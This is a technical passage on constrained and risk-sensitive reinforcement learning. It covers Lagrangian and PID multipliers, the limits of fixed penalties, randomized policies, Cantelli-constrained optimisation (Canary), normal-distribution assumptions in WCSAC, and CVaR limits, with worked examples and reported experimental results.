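2. Change λ by η(p − ε), where η is a step size, but never let it fall below zero.
3. Update the policy to increase E[R] − λp.

The multiplier therefore rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy is strictly within it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. With η = 0 the multiplier stays constant, so the method is a fixed penalty.

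Suppose the fast route's crash probability is 5%, the limit is 3.5% and η is 1,200. The robot starts on the fast route with λ = 0. Each update adds 1,200 × 0.015 = 18, so after four updates λ is 72. This is above 60, so the robot switches to the slow route. The slow route has no crashes, so the next update subtracts 1,200 × 0.035 = 42. At λ = 30 the fast route looks better again, and the robot switches back.

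The robot never stops switching routes. In the long run it takes the fast route in 70% of the updates, because only that share keeps λ from drifting up or down. Its average crash probability is then exactly 3.5%, although neither route has that probability.

When the best policy is unique for the right multiplier, the method can converge. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent with learned multipliers tracked power demand while keeping temperatures within bounds. It had a lower violation rate than agents with small or large fixed weights.

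### Why the multiplier oscillates

A neural-network policy changes gradually, which adds a delay between a change in λ and the resulting change in p. λ rises while p is above the limit and peaks just as p comes down to it, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious than it needs to be. λ then falls until p climbs back to the limit, and by then the penalty is too small to stop p from going over.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, and integral control tends to overshoot. A common correction is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two terms:

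$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial).$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are adjustable weights. The proportional term, K_PΔ, shrinks with the excess, so the penalty can fall before the policy reaches the limit. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost even while the policy is within the limit.

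Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with limits on average cost. When a four-legged robot had to reach buttons among hazards, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried. A much larger K_I could also remove the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

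*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) applies the proportional and integral terms to a failure probability. In its simulation, a car follows another closely and must keep a minimum gap for four seconds, with the failure probability limited to 10% or 0.1%. The paper compares this method with a penalty on the squared excess over the limit. With a small penalty weight, the failure probability exceeded the limit, and with a large one it swung rapidly. The ordinary Lagrangian method also oscillated at the 10% limit. The proportional-integral method met both limits and earned the highest reward among the methods that did so.

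The tilted-quantile method corrects for a multiplier that rises faster than it falls, and a strict limit makes that imbalance much worse. If the limit is 0.1% and an untrained policy fails half the time, it takes 499 updates with a policy that never fails to undo one update with the untrained policy. Peng and colleagues therefore stop accumulating the excess over the limit while it is above 20 percentage points, and accumulate it more slowly while it is between 5 and 20 points.

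They describe their method as fairly insensitive to its settings. But when they varied the settings with the limit at 10%, the failure probability ranged from 8.4% to 11.8%, so it exceeded the limit under some settings.

Violations during training are still common. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, compared ordinary and PID multipliers with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their method estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier and compensates for that drift. It also starts with a loose budget and gradually tightens it. The table shows violation rates during training for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). TRPO restricts how far each update can change the policy.

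| Algorithm and simulated task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing car driving to goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, car pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing car driving to goals | 64% | 49% | 34% |

PID control helped in all four cases, but the policies still violated the constraint in 45% to 72% of the measurements. PID control also has more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) points out. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trace part of the instability to the Lagrangian itself. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier λ, so the exact best response is an extreme value of λ. Their alternative avoids these extreme responses, and it met its average-cost budget in all six test settings.

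### A choice that no fixed penalty makes

Even with a perfectly tuned penalty, an agent may not choose the best action that the limit permits. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, and its probability of failure must not exceed 5%.

| Action | Average reward | Failure probability | Score with penalty M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Moderate | 12 | 3.5% | 12 − 0.035M |
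| Risky | 20 | 7% | 20 − 0.07M |

The limit rules out the risky action, so the moderate action is the best single choice. The moderate action beats the safe one only if the penalty M is below about 57, and beats the risky one only if M is above about 229, so no value of M makes the agent choose it. The agent takes the risky action when M is below about 143 and the safe action when M is above that.

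The moderate action loses because it offers too little reward for its risk. Choosing the safe and risky actions equally often would also give a failure probability of 3.5%, but with an average reward of 15. A fixed penalty can select the moderate action only if that action's reward is at least 15. In general, as Ramirez and colleagues explain, fixed weights can select only options on the outer edge of the available trade-offs, so they miss any option that a mix of others would outperform.

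*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives a similar example in which the limit on failure probability is 0.4 percentage points for each point of average reward. Again there are three actions, and the middle one is the best that meets the limit. A penalty below 125 selects an action that is too dangerous, and a penalty above 125 selects one that earns less than the middle one. Ayton and Williams credit Undurti and How (2010) with showing that some problems with a failure limit have no suitable penalty.

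The planning algorithm Vulcan checks risk directly. For each possible sequence of safe states, it multiplies the chances of surviving each action to get a product S, then gives the sequence a risk score of (1 − S)/S. The average of these scores, counting failed sequences as zero, equals the policy's failure probability. Vulcan can therefore guarantee that the failure probability stays within the limit by rejecting any plan that contains a sequence whose score is too high.

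In the three-action example, the moderate action scores 0.035/0.965, or 3.6%, and passes, while the risky action scores 7.5% and fails. The test is slightly too strict, since an action with a failure probability of exactly 5% would score 5.3%. On problems small enough to solve exactly, Ayton and Williams found that Vulcan's plans fell short of the best reward by a few per cent on average.

### Mixing a safe action with a risky one

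If the agent can choose at random, it can do better than the moderate action. Let q be the probability of taking the risky action, with the safe action otherwise. The failure probability is 0.07q, so the limit allows q = 5/7. The average reward is then

$$\tfrac{2}{7}\times 10 + \tfrac{5}{7}\times 20 \approx 17.1.$$

A fixed penalty can't make this mixture the unique optimum either. At M = 142.9, the safe action, the risky action and every mixture of the two all score 10, so the best mixture scores no higher than taking the risky action every time.

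The Lagrangian method handles the ties by switching between the risky and safe actions. Its multiplier moves up and down around 142.9, and the agent takes the risky action in 5/7 of the updates. The failure probability averaged over training meets the limit, but whenever training stops, the final policy takes either the risky action, which breaks the limit, or the safe one, which earns only 10.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even in quite ordinary tasks, there can be no fixed weights that single out a policy that does what the task requires. In one such task, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another region. In their simulation, an ordinary Lagrangian learner took about 8,000 updates to change its behaviour after the multiplier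 had crossed the critical value.

They solve this by continuing to update the multiplier λ after training. The agent learns what to do for every value of λ, which then records how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. They prove that the long-run averages meet the constraints, provided that some policy meets them by a margin, rewards are bounded and the agent's estimates are unbiased.

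This guarantee suits an agent that divides its time between regions better than one that risks disaster. The multiplier starts at zero, so in the three-action example the agent would take the risky action until λ passed 142.9. If a robot is destroyed on an early trip, it cannot make later trips to bring the average down.

In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) build the random choice into the policy. They prove that, under mild continuity conditions, an optimal policy can choose between at most two actions in each state by flipping a biased coin. If the failure limit is zero, the policy can be deterministic.

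In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal beyond several dangerous regions. At a failure probability of 17%, the best deterministic policy drove around them and earned an average reward of 0.87. A randomized policy earned 1.83 at the same failure probability because it sometimes took the short path between the regions and otherwise made a wider detour. The advantage disappeared at a limit of about 22%, where a deterministic policy could take the short path every time.

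For harder tasks, Shen and colleagues train several policies with different limits and calculate which two to combine, and in what proportion. On a simulated navigation task, this raised the reward of two existing algorithms, but only over ranges of the cost limit where the trade-off curve had a dent. The calculation averages over complete episodes, which corresponds to choosing a policy by coin toss once per episode, but the published procedure tosses the coin at every step. A robot that keeps switching between two routes may follow neither, and its failure probability can differ from the calculated one.

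### Is it acceptable to toss a coin over a catastrophe?

Mixing is easiest to justify for a large fleet. Over 7,000 trips, an operator can expect 350 failures from the 5/7 mixture, the same number a 5% limit allows. If only the total number of failures matters, the risk doesn't have to be the same on every trip. Every passenger also faces the same 5% risk before the toss.

The toss determines the risk of each trip before the robot acts. On 5,000 of those trips, the robot then takes an action with a 7% failure probability, which the mixture allows because other trips are safer. Those safer trips do not protect the passengers on the riskier ones. If the limit is a promise to each passenger about the trip they actually take, the mixture breaks that promise.

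Ayton and Williams prefer policies without randomness because they are easier to interpret and repeat. Random policies are hard to carry out reliably, especially when several agents have to coordinate. But ruling out random policies lowers the reward by about 5.1 points in the three-action example, and the best non-random policy is generally much harder to compute.

A designer who objects to the coin toss can require every action the agent might choose to meet the limit on its own, which rules out the risky action even as part of a mixture. Requiring the limit to hold from every state, as Shen and colleagues do, isn't enough, because the average over the coin toss can still meet it.

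### What a sufficiently large penalty guarantees

Although no fixed penalty selects the moderate action, a large enough one can still keep the failure probability below 5%. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* for the case where failure means exceeding a cost budget. They add the cost so far to the state, subtract a penalty in every episode that exceeds the budget, and scale up later penalties to cancel the effect of discounting.

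The argument is short. Let G be the difference between the highest average return of any policy and the highest average return of a policy that never fails. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as the never-failing one, which pays no penalty. Its extra return is at most G, so its average penalty can't be more than G either. If each failure costs at least M points, then Mp ≤ G, and

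$$p \le \frac{G}{M}.$$

Any M of at least G/ε therefore meets the limit. In the three-action example, G is 20 − 10 = 10, so M = 200 is enough for a 5% limit. The scores are then 10 for the safe action, 5 for the moderate one and 6 for the risky one. The agent takes the safe action, which meets the limit but earns 2 points less than the moderate action and 7.1 less than the best mixture. Adding the cost so far to the state doesn't help here, because there is only one decision.

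Jiang and colleagues also show that if every failing episode carries the same total penalty, the resulting policy earns the most reward possible under *some* failure limit. But the penalty determines which limit that is, and the designer can't choose the limit freely. Here, penalties below 142.9 give the best policy for a limit of 7%, larger ones give the best policy for a limit of zero, and none gives the best policy for a limit of 5%.

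Both results assume that some policy never goes over the budget. If every policy fails more than 5% of the time, as may be the case in the harder version of Geibel and Wysotzki's tank task, no penalty, however large, will lower the failure rate to 5%. To calculate a large enough M, the designer also needs G or an upper bound on it, which can be hard to find without solving much of the original problem.

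The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum of the penalised problem. A learning algorithm may not find it, and a very large penalty can make learning harder, as it did for the four-legged robot. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm starts with a high weight and cuts it by 5% whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the budget, down to a fixed minimum. This makes the policy less cautious over time, but the rule is based on the worst recent episode, so it isn't designed to meet a chosen limit on failure probability, such as 5% or 3.5%.

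## Can variance be used to enforce a failure limit?

A variance penalty on the return doesn't cap the failure probability, because a high enough average return can make up for the risk. A designer can still use variance to enforce a cap by measuring it on the cost return and putting it in a constraint. The mean and standard deviation of the cost return are then enough to guarantee that few episodes exceed a cost threshold, whatever the distribution of costs. Enforcing this guarantee substantially reduces reward, and the guarantee depends on good estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

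### From variance to a failure limit

Let C be the total cost of an episode, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and suppose an episode fails when C exceeds a threshold d. By Cantelli's inequality, for any λ > 0,

$$P(C \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

This follows from Markov's inequality. For any u ≥ 0, if C − μ is at least λ, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (λ + u)². The average of (C − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so P(C − μ ≥ λ) is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². That fraction is smallest at u = σ²/λ, where it equals the right-hand side above.

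Now set λ = d − μ and require the bound to be at most ε. Rearranging gives (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², and taking square roots gives

$$\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1}\;\sigma \;\le\; d.$$

The average cost must therefore lie a certain number of standard deviations below the threshold, and the failure limit fixes that number:

| Failure limit | Margin for any distribution | Margin for a normal distribution |
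|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 3.5% | 5.25 | 1.81 |
| 2% | 7.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 |

With a threshold of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the average cost can be at most 56.4 under a 5% limit and 47.5 under a 3.5% limit. If the designer knew that costs were normally distributed, the average could be as high as 83.6 under the 5% limit and 81.9 under the 3.5% limit.

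This removes two difficulties with the penalty weight β. The weight on the spread follows from ε, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. Both sides of the constraint are also in units of cost, so rescaling the costs and the threshold together doesn't affect which policies satisfy it.

### What the larger margin buys

Suppose a policy's cost is 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the other 5%. The mean cost is 5 and the standard deviation is 21.8. If the threshold is 50 and the failure limit is 3.5%, the normal margin gives 5 + 1.81 × 21.8 = 44.5, so the policy passes even though it fails in 5% of episodes. The Cantelli margin gives 119, so the policy doesn't pass under that test.

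The same policy shows that no smaller margin works for every distribution. At a 5% limit, its mean cost plus 4.36 standard deviations is exactly 100, and exactly 5% of its episodes have that cost. A designer who knows more about the distribution can use a smaller margin. If the distribution has a single peak, for example, about 2.8 standard deviations are enough at 5% and about 3.4 at 3.5%. But in tasks with rare crashes, the cost distribution often has two peaks, one for ordinary episodes and one for crashes.

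However, the constraint rejects many safe policies. Suppose the threshold is 12 and a policy's episodes cost either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The policy never fails, but its mean and standard deviation are both 5, so at a 5% limit the left-hand side of the constraint is 26.8, which exceeds the threshold. If every episode cost 10, the standard deviation would be zero and the policy would pass. An agent could therefore satisfy the constraint by raising the cost of its zero-cost episodes, much as a variance penalty can lead an agent to give up reward.

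### How Canary works

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, revised in September 2026, Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess build this constraint into a learning algorithm called Canary. They use the squared form,

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 - (d-\mu)^2 \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu \le d.$$

Without the condition on the mean, a policy could satisfy the Cantelli condition and still fail in every episode. For example, if the threshold is 100 and the policy's cost is always 200, its variance is zero and the squared expression is −10,000.

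Canary extends constrained policy optimisation (CPO), whose predictions of return and cost work only for sums of per-step quantities. The mean cost has this form, but the variance also requires the second moment, E[C²], which is the mean of the squared total cost of an episode.

The solution is to split the square into steps. Let y be the cost accumulated before the current step. A step with cost c raises the squared total from y² to (y + c)², so its contribution is

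$$\tilde c = c^2 + 2yc.$$

For example, an episode with costs of 3, 0 and 4 has a total of 7. The contributions are 9, 0 and 16 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 40, which add up to 49. The second moment is therefore the average total of this augmented cost, and the agent can learn to predict it like any other cost. (If costs are discounted, the formula contains extra discount factors.)

The cost of 4 would have contributed only 16 if it had come first, so the agent has to track the episode's cost so far. Canary adds this running cost, y, to the state, along with the current discount factor. Xia and Yu's method for mean-variance problems similarly adds the reward earned so far. The square of the average cost, μ², has no per-step equivalent, so Canary predicts the new policy's average cost and squares the prediction.

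Each ordinary update looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost figures satisfy both conditions, within CPO's cap on the size of the change. If no such policy exists, Canary takes a recovery step. The choice goes as follows:

1. If no allowed change brings the predicted mean cost down to the threshold, the agent ignores reward and reduces the mean cost as far as it can.
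2. If the mean can meet the threshold but the squared Cantelli expression can't reach zero, the agent ignores reward and reduces that expression as far as it can, while keeping the mean at or below the threshold.
3. If both conditions are within reach, the agent makes the ordinary update.

Suppose the threshold is 100 and the failure limit is 2%, so the margin is 7 standard deviations. If a policy's mean cost is 150, the agent first has to reduce the mean. At a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean plus the margin is 150, which is still above the threshold, so the agent has to reduce the mean or the standard deviation further. At a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 4, the total is 93, and the agent can pursue reward again.

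Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far an ordinary update can overshoot the Cantelli constraint. Like CPO's bound, it becomes useless as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, so it guarantees nothing in their experiments, which use undiscounted costs. It also assumes that the agent's estimates are exact, and it doesn't apply to recovery steps.

### Three tasks with a 2% limit

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks:

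- In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward as fast as it can, and each movement costs energy. An episode fails if the total exceeds 150.
- In PointGoal, a robot drives to randomly placed targets and incurs a cost in hazardous areas. The threshold is 100.
- In IcyLake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and pays 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The threshold is 5.5.

They compared it with four other algorithms. PPO ignores the cost, and CPO receives a cost of 1 for each failed episode. CPPO limits CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes, by adjusting a penalty weight. CVaR-CPO also limits CVaR, but with CPO-style updates.

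Each algorithm had 30 training runs per task, with a failure limit of 2%. The table gives averages over the second half of training. A run counts as within the limit if its average failure rate over that period was at most 2%.

| Task | Method | Failure rate | Runs within the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
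| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest failure rate in every task, and it was the only method with an average below 2% in all three. Eight of its 90 runs still went over the limit, four in PointGoal and four in IcyLake. The spread between the IcyLake runs is so large that at least one of those four must have failed in 9% or more of its episodes. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many runs within the limit and a higher average return.

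Canary gave up a lot of reward. In EcoAnt, it earned 81 against 203 for CPO, although CPO broke the limit in every run. The comparison doesn't show how much of that loss was necessary. CPO failed 3% of the time with a target of 2%, so giving it a target of 1% might bring its failure rate below 2% with a return above 81. Tangri and Calliess didn't try this. Unequal tuning doesn't explain Canary's lead in meeting the limit, though, because they tuned only CPPO.

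In PointGoal, Canary's return was about 6% of unconstrained PPO's. Tetteh and Fleming had a similar problem on the original version of this task. One of their methods adjusted its penalty weight using the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the last ten episodes' costs. As the penalty grew, the return approached zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25. The spread in costs affected only the weight. The penalty still applied to the average cost, so the agent had no direct incentive to choose actions with more predictable costs. Canary's updates do provide that incentive, but its threshold of 100 was also much looser.

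### Where the caution comes from

At a 2% limit, the Cantelli constraint requires the average cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the threshold. With Canary's typical policy, the average cost ended up only 6.1 standard deviations below the threshold in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Averaged over the second half of training, every run in these two tasks violated the constraint.

At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is below 2.6% in EcoAnt and 3.8% in PointGoal. The actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of these runs therefore met the 2% limit because the inequality is loose. It did not guarantee that they would, and such a guarantee is the main reason for using it.

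In IcyLake, by contrast, 22 of the 30 runs satisfied the Cantelli constraint with slack, so the agent gave up reward that even this strict constraint would have allowed.

In a separate IcyLake experiment with a threshold of 15, Tangri and Calliess varied the failure limit and trained 500 times. The failure rates settled at between a quarter and a half of the limit. At that ratio, a 5% limit would produce policies that fail between 1.25% and 2.5% of the time. The failure rate took about 20,000 steps to fall from 30% to 10% at every setting, so a stricter limit didn't noticeably slow this part of learning.

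The ratio of the actual failure rate to the limit varies between tasks, so a designer can't reliably compensate by setting a looser limit, such as 15% for a policy that should fail at most 5% of the time. In the main experiments, Canary's average failure rate was about a tenth of the limit in EcoAnt and four-fifths of it in IcyLake. A looser limit that works in one task could let the policy fail too often in another, and the designer would have to measure the failure rate anyway.

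### How noisy is each constraint?

The second argument for Canary is about estimation. An agent can only estimate its failure probability and the variance of its cost, and random errors in these estimates can push an update in the wrong direction. Tangri and Calliess measure these errors by the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value.

An agent can estimate its failure probability p by running N episodes and counting the failures. The relative variance of this estimate is (1 − p)/(pN), or roughly 1 divided by the expected number of failures. For a fixed number of episodes, the relative error therefore grows as the policy gets safer. With 1,000 episodes and p = 5%, the expected number of failures is 50, and the typical error is about 14% of the true value. At p = 0.5%, the expected number is only five, and the typical error rises to about 45%.

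The other constraints use different shares of the batch:

| Constraint on | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Those that fail | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | The worst fraction ε | 1/(εN) |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | Those with any cost | 1/(fN) |

Here f is the share of episodes that carry any cost. Canary has the advantage when costs are dense, meaning that f is greater than ε. In EcoAnt, every movement uses energy, so practically every episode contributes to Canary's estimates, however strict the failure limit is. The same scaling applies to the gradients that determine the direction of each update. Consistent with the theory, as the limit became stricter on IcyLake, the measured noise grew for the failure probability and CVaR but stayed flat for Canary.

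The training results are weaker evidence for this explanation. Canary's failure rate fluctuated the least in every task, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points in EcoAnt, against 0.42 for CPO. But Canary's failure rate was close to zero, which limits how much it can fluctuate. Those standard deviations were about 70% of the failure rate for Canary and 14% for CPO.

The constant factor also matters a lot when disasters are rare. The theory assumes that a few extreme episodes don't dominate the average of C² or its gradient. Suppose 99% of episodes cost 1 and the other 1% are disasters that cost 100. Every episode has a cost, so f = 1, and the noise should be very small according to the formula 1/(fN). But disasters account for 99% of E[C²], and the relative variance of its estimate is about 97/N, almost the same as the 99/N from counting disasters. If a batch contains no disasters,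 the policy looks perfectly safe, as the fast route does after 20 trips without a crash.

Canary can therefore detect danger early only if ordinary episodes contain signs of it. For example, wide variation in a robot's energy use is a sign of danger before its battery runs out, but there is no such sign when a robot drives normally until it crashes.

Canary also treats its estimated mean and variance as exact. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead applies Cantelli's inequality to the agent's epistemic uncertainty about a risk, not to the randomness of the cost. If the agent's estimate of a risk has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the agent can be at least 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 1 + 4.36 × 0.5, or about 3.2%.

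### When the cost is all or nothing

Many failures have no intermediate stages. Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot crashes, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so Cantelli's bound on the chance of reaching a cost of 1 is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + (1-p)^2} = p.$$

The bound is exact, so a policy satisfies the Cantelli constraint at a threshold of 1 if and only if its crash probability p is at most ε. The constraint therefore no longer rejects safe policies. But only crashes carry a cost, so f equals p. The relative variance is then 1/(pN), the same as for counting crashes, and the noise advantage is gone. Any policy within the limit has sparse costs, because f = p ≤ ε.

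The exact result also depends on where the designer puts the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 separates crashes from safe trips as well as a threshold of 1 does, but at p = 5% it raises Cantelli's bound from 5% to 19%, so the constraint would reject a policy that meets the limit.

An all-or-nothing cost therefore gives the designer no advantage over limiting the crash probability directly. A graded cost, such as one that rises as the robot approaches an obstacle, can give the agent more to learn from, but the bound is then usually loose again. The designer also has to make sure that a total cost above the threshold corresponds to the failure they want to prevent.

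### What happens if the agent assumes normal costs

An agent can avoid the large Cantelli margin by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, take this approach. Their algorithm learns the mean and variance of the future cost for each state and action. It then calculates CVaR from the formula for a normal distribution and raises an adjustable penalty weight whenever the result exceeds the threshold. In effect, the constraint is

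$$\mu + \frac{\varphi(z_\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\,\sigma \le d,$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z_ε is the normal margin from the first table. The total margin is 2.06 standard deviations at ε = 5% and 2.21 at 3.5%, less than half the Cantelli margin.

Yang and colleagues' method worked in a simple test, where a robot had to reach a fixed goal while avoiding one fixed hazard. With a threshold of 15 and ε = 10%, the worst tenth of 300 test episodes had an average cost of 14.3, compared with 141.8 for a similar algorithm that limited only the average cost. The method's average return was also lower, at −0.43 compared with 0.27. The test episodes came from only three training runs. Yang and colleagues suggested exploring alternatives to the assumption of a normal distribution.

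A follow-up paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), shows how the assumption can fail. In a toy game, a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. Riskier missions yield more information but leave more traces, which count as costs. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions. The total cost is the sum of many independent amounts, so its distribution is close to normal, and the algorithm kept the average of the worst tenth of total costs within its limit.

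In the other version, spies who have gathered too little information after five missions have to retire. Total costs then form two clusters, a low one for spies who retire early and a high one for those who continue. The algorithm based on the normal distribution broke its limit at ε = 10%. Its results became less safe at smaller ε, where the shape of the upper tail matters most. A version that directly learned the quantiles of the cost met the limit in both games.

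Canary's results show that a normal distribution can greatly understate the probability of failure far out in the tail. In EcoAnt, the policy's average cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the threshold. A normal distribution predicts a failure probability of about one in a billion at that distance, but the actual rate was about one in 500. Tangri and Calliess calculate that the normal distribution understated the failure rate by a factor of about 2 million in EcoAnt and 30,000 in PointGoal.

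WCSAC would not necessarily miss its limit by factors this large, because they describe policies 5 or 6 standard deviations from the threshold, and WCSAC allows policies to come much closer. If its estimates of the mean and variance are correct, Cantelli's inequality implies that a policy that just meets its constraint fails in at most 19% of episodes when ε is 5%, and in at most 17% when ε is 3.5%. These bounds are about four and five times the intended limits.

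Tangri and Calliess left WCSAC out of their experiments because it learns from old data, unlike the algorithms they compared. Tetteh and Fleming tested a version of it on four simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, setting ε at 10% and the cost budget at 25. For a two-legged cheetah and a four-legged robot, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was within the budget in all three training runs. However, the four-legged robot had a return of −683, while another method had a return of 2,656 and also stayed within the budget. On the other two tasks, the cost of the worst tenth was over the budget, averaging 34 for a two-legged walker and 180 for a one-legged hopper.

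Those two failures may be due more to the penalty weight than to the normal assumption. Tetteh and Fleming replaced WCSAC's adjustable weight with a fixed weight of 5, while their own method used weights of 20 to 30 on the same tasks. A fixed weight does not increase when the cost stays over the budget, so even a perfect estimate of the tail would not have guaranteed that the policy met its limit.

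## When must the severity of a failure be limited as well as its probability?

A failure-probability limit restricts how often an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Suppose the threshold is 25 and at most 5% of episodes may exceed it. The last column gives the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

| Policy | Failure probability | Passes the failure limit? | Average of worst 5% |
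|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 26 in 4% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 4% | Yes | 20.8 |
| Costs 1,000 in 4% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 4% | Yes | 800 |
| Costs 26 in 6% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 6% | No | 26 |

The second policy satisfies the limit and the third violates it, although the second policy's failures have about 38 times the cost. The limit also gives the agent no incentive to contain the damage once an episode has failed. A robot whose cost has reached 26 can go on to 1,000 without further penalty.

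If every failure does the same damage, limiting the probability of failure is enough. A designer also needs to limit severity when failures differ in size and the agent's behaviour affects how bad they are. The usual tool is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average in the last column.

### Calculating CVaR

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a convenient formula for CVaR in 2000:

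$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,E\big[\max(C-t,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The value-at-risk (VaR) is a value of t that gives the minimum. The formula therefore starts from the VaR and adds the average excess above it, divided by ε because all the excess falls within the worst ε share of episodes.

Suppose an episode has a loss of 100 with probability 3.5% and no loss otherwise, and the tail level is 5%. Fewer than 5% of episodes have a loss, so the VaR is 0. At t = 0, the formula gives a CVaR of 3.5/0.05 = 70. This matches the average over the worst 50 of 1,000 episodes, of which 35 have a loss of 100 and 15 have none. If the probability of a loss falls to 1%, the VaR is still 0 but the CVaR falls to 20.

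Many papers define CVaR as the average cost of episodes at or above the VaR. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) treats this definition as equivalent to an average over quantiles, which is true for smooth distributions but not for all-or-nothing losses. In the 3.5% example, every episode is at or above the VaR of 0, so the first definition gives a CVaR of 3.5 instead of 70.

### What a CVaR limit adds

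A CVaR limit of d at tail level ε implies the matching chance constraint, because CVaR can't be lower than the VaR. If the worst 5% of episodes lose at most 25 on average, no more than 5% of episodes can lose more than 25. The reverse doesn't hold, because the policy that loses 100 in 3.5% of episodes meets this chance constraint but has a CVaR of 70.

CVaR also restricts larger losses more tightly. If costs can't be negative, then for any cost k above d,

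$$P(C \ge k) \le \frac{\varepsilon\,d}{k}.$$

With ε = 5% and d = 25, at most 0.5% of episodes can have a loss of 250 or more, and at most 0.125% can have a loss of 1,000 or more. There is still no maximum loss, because a loss of a million is allowed if it is rare enough.

If every failure causes the same loss of 100, the CVaR at the 5% level is 2,000 times the failure probability, up to a maximum of 100. A CVaR limit of 70 is then the same as a failure-probability limit of 3.5%, so using CVaR adds nothing. The CVaR is 100 at any failure probability of 5% or more, so it is the same for a policy that fails 5% of the time as for one that fails 50% of the time.

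### Learning from the worst episodes

*BCPPO* (2026) separates methods that estimate the tail from sampled episodes from methods that learn a whole distribution of costs. The sampled version follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With t held at the VaR, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,E\big[\max(C-\mathrm{VaR},\,0)\;\omega\big],$$

where ω is the same sum of gradients as in the earlier formulas. Only episodes above the VaR contribute, in proportion to their excess, which is why these estimates are noisy.

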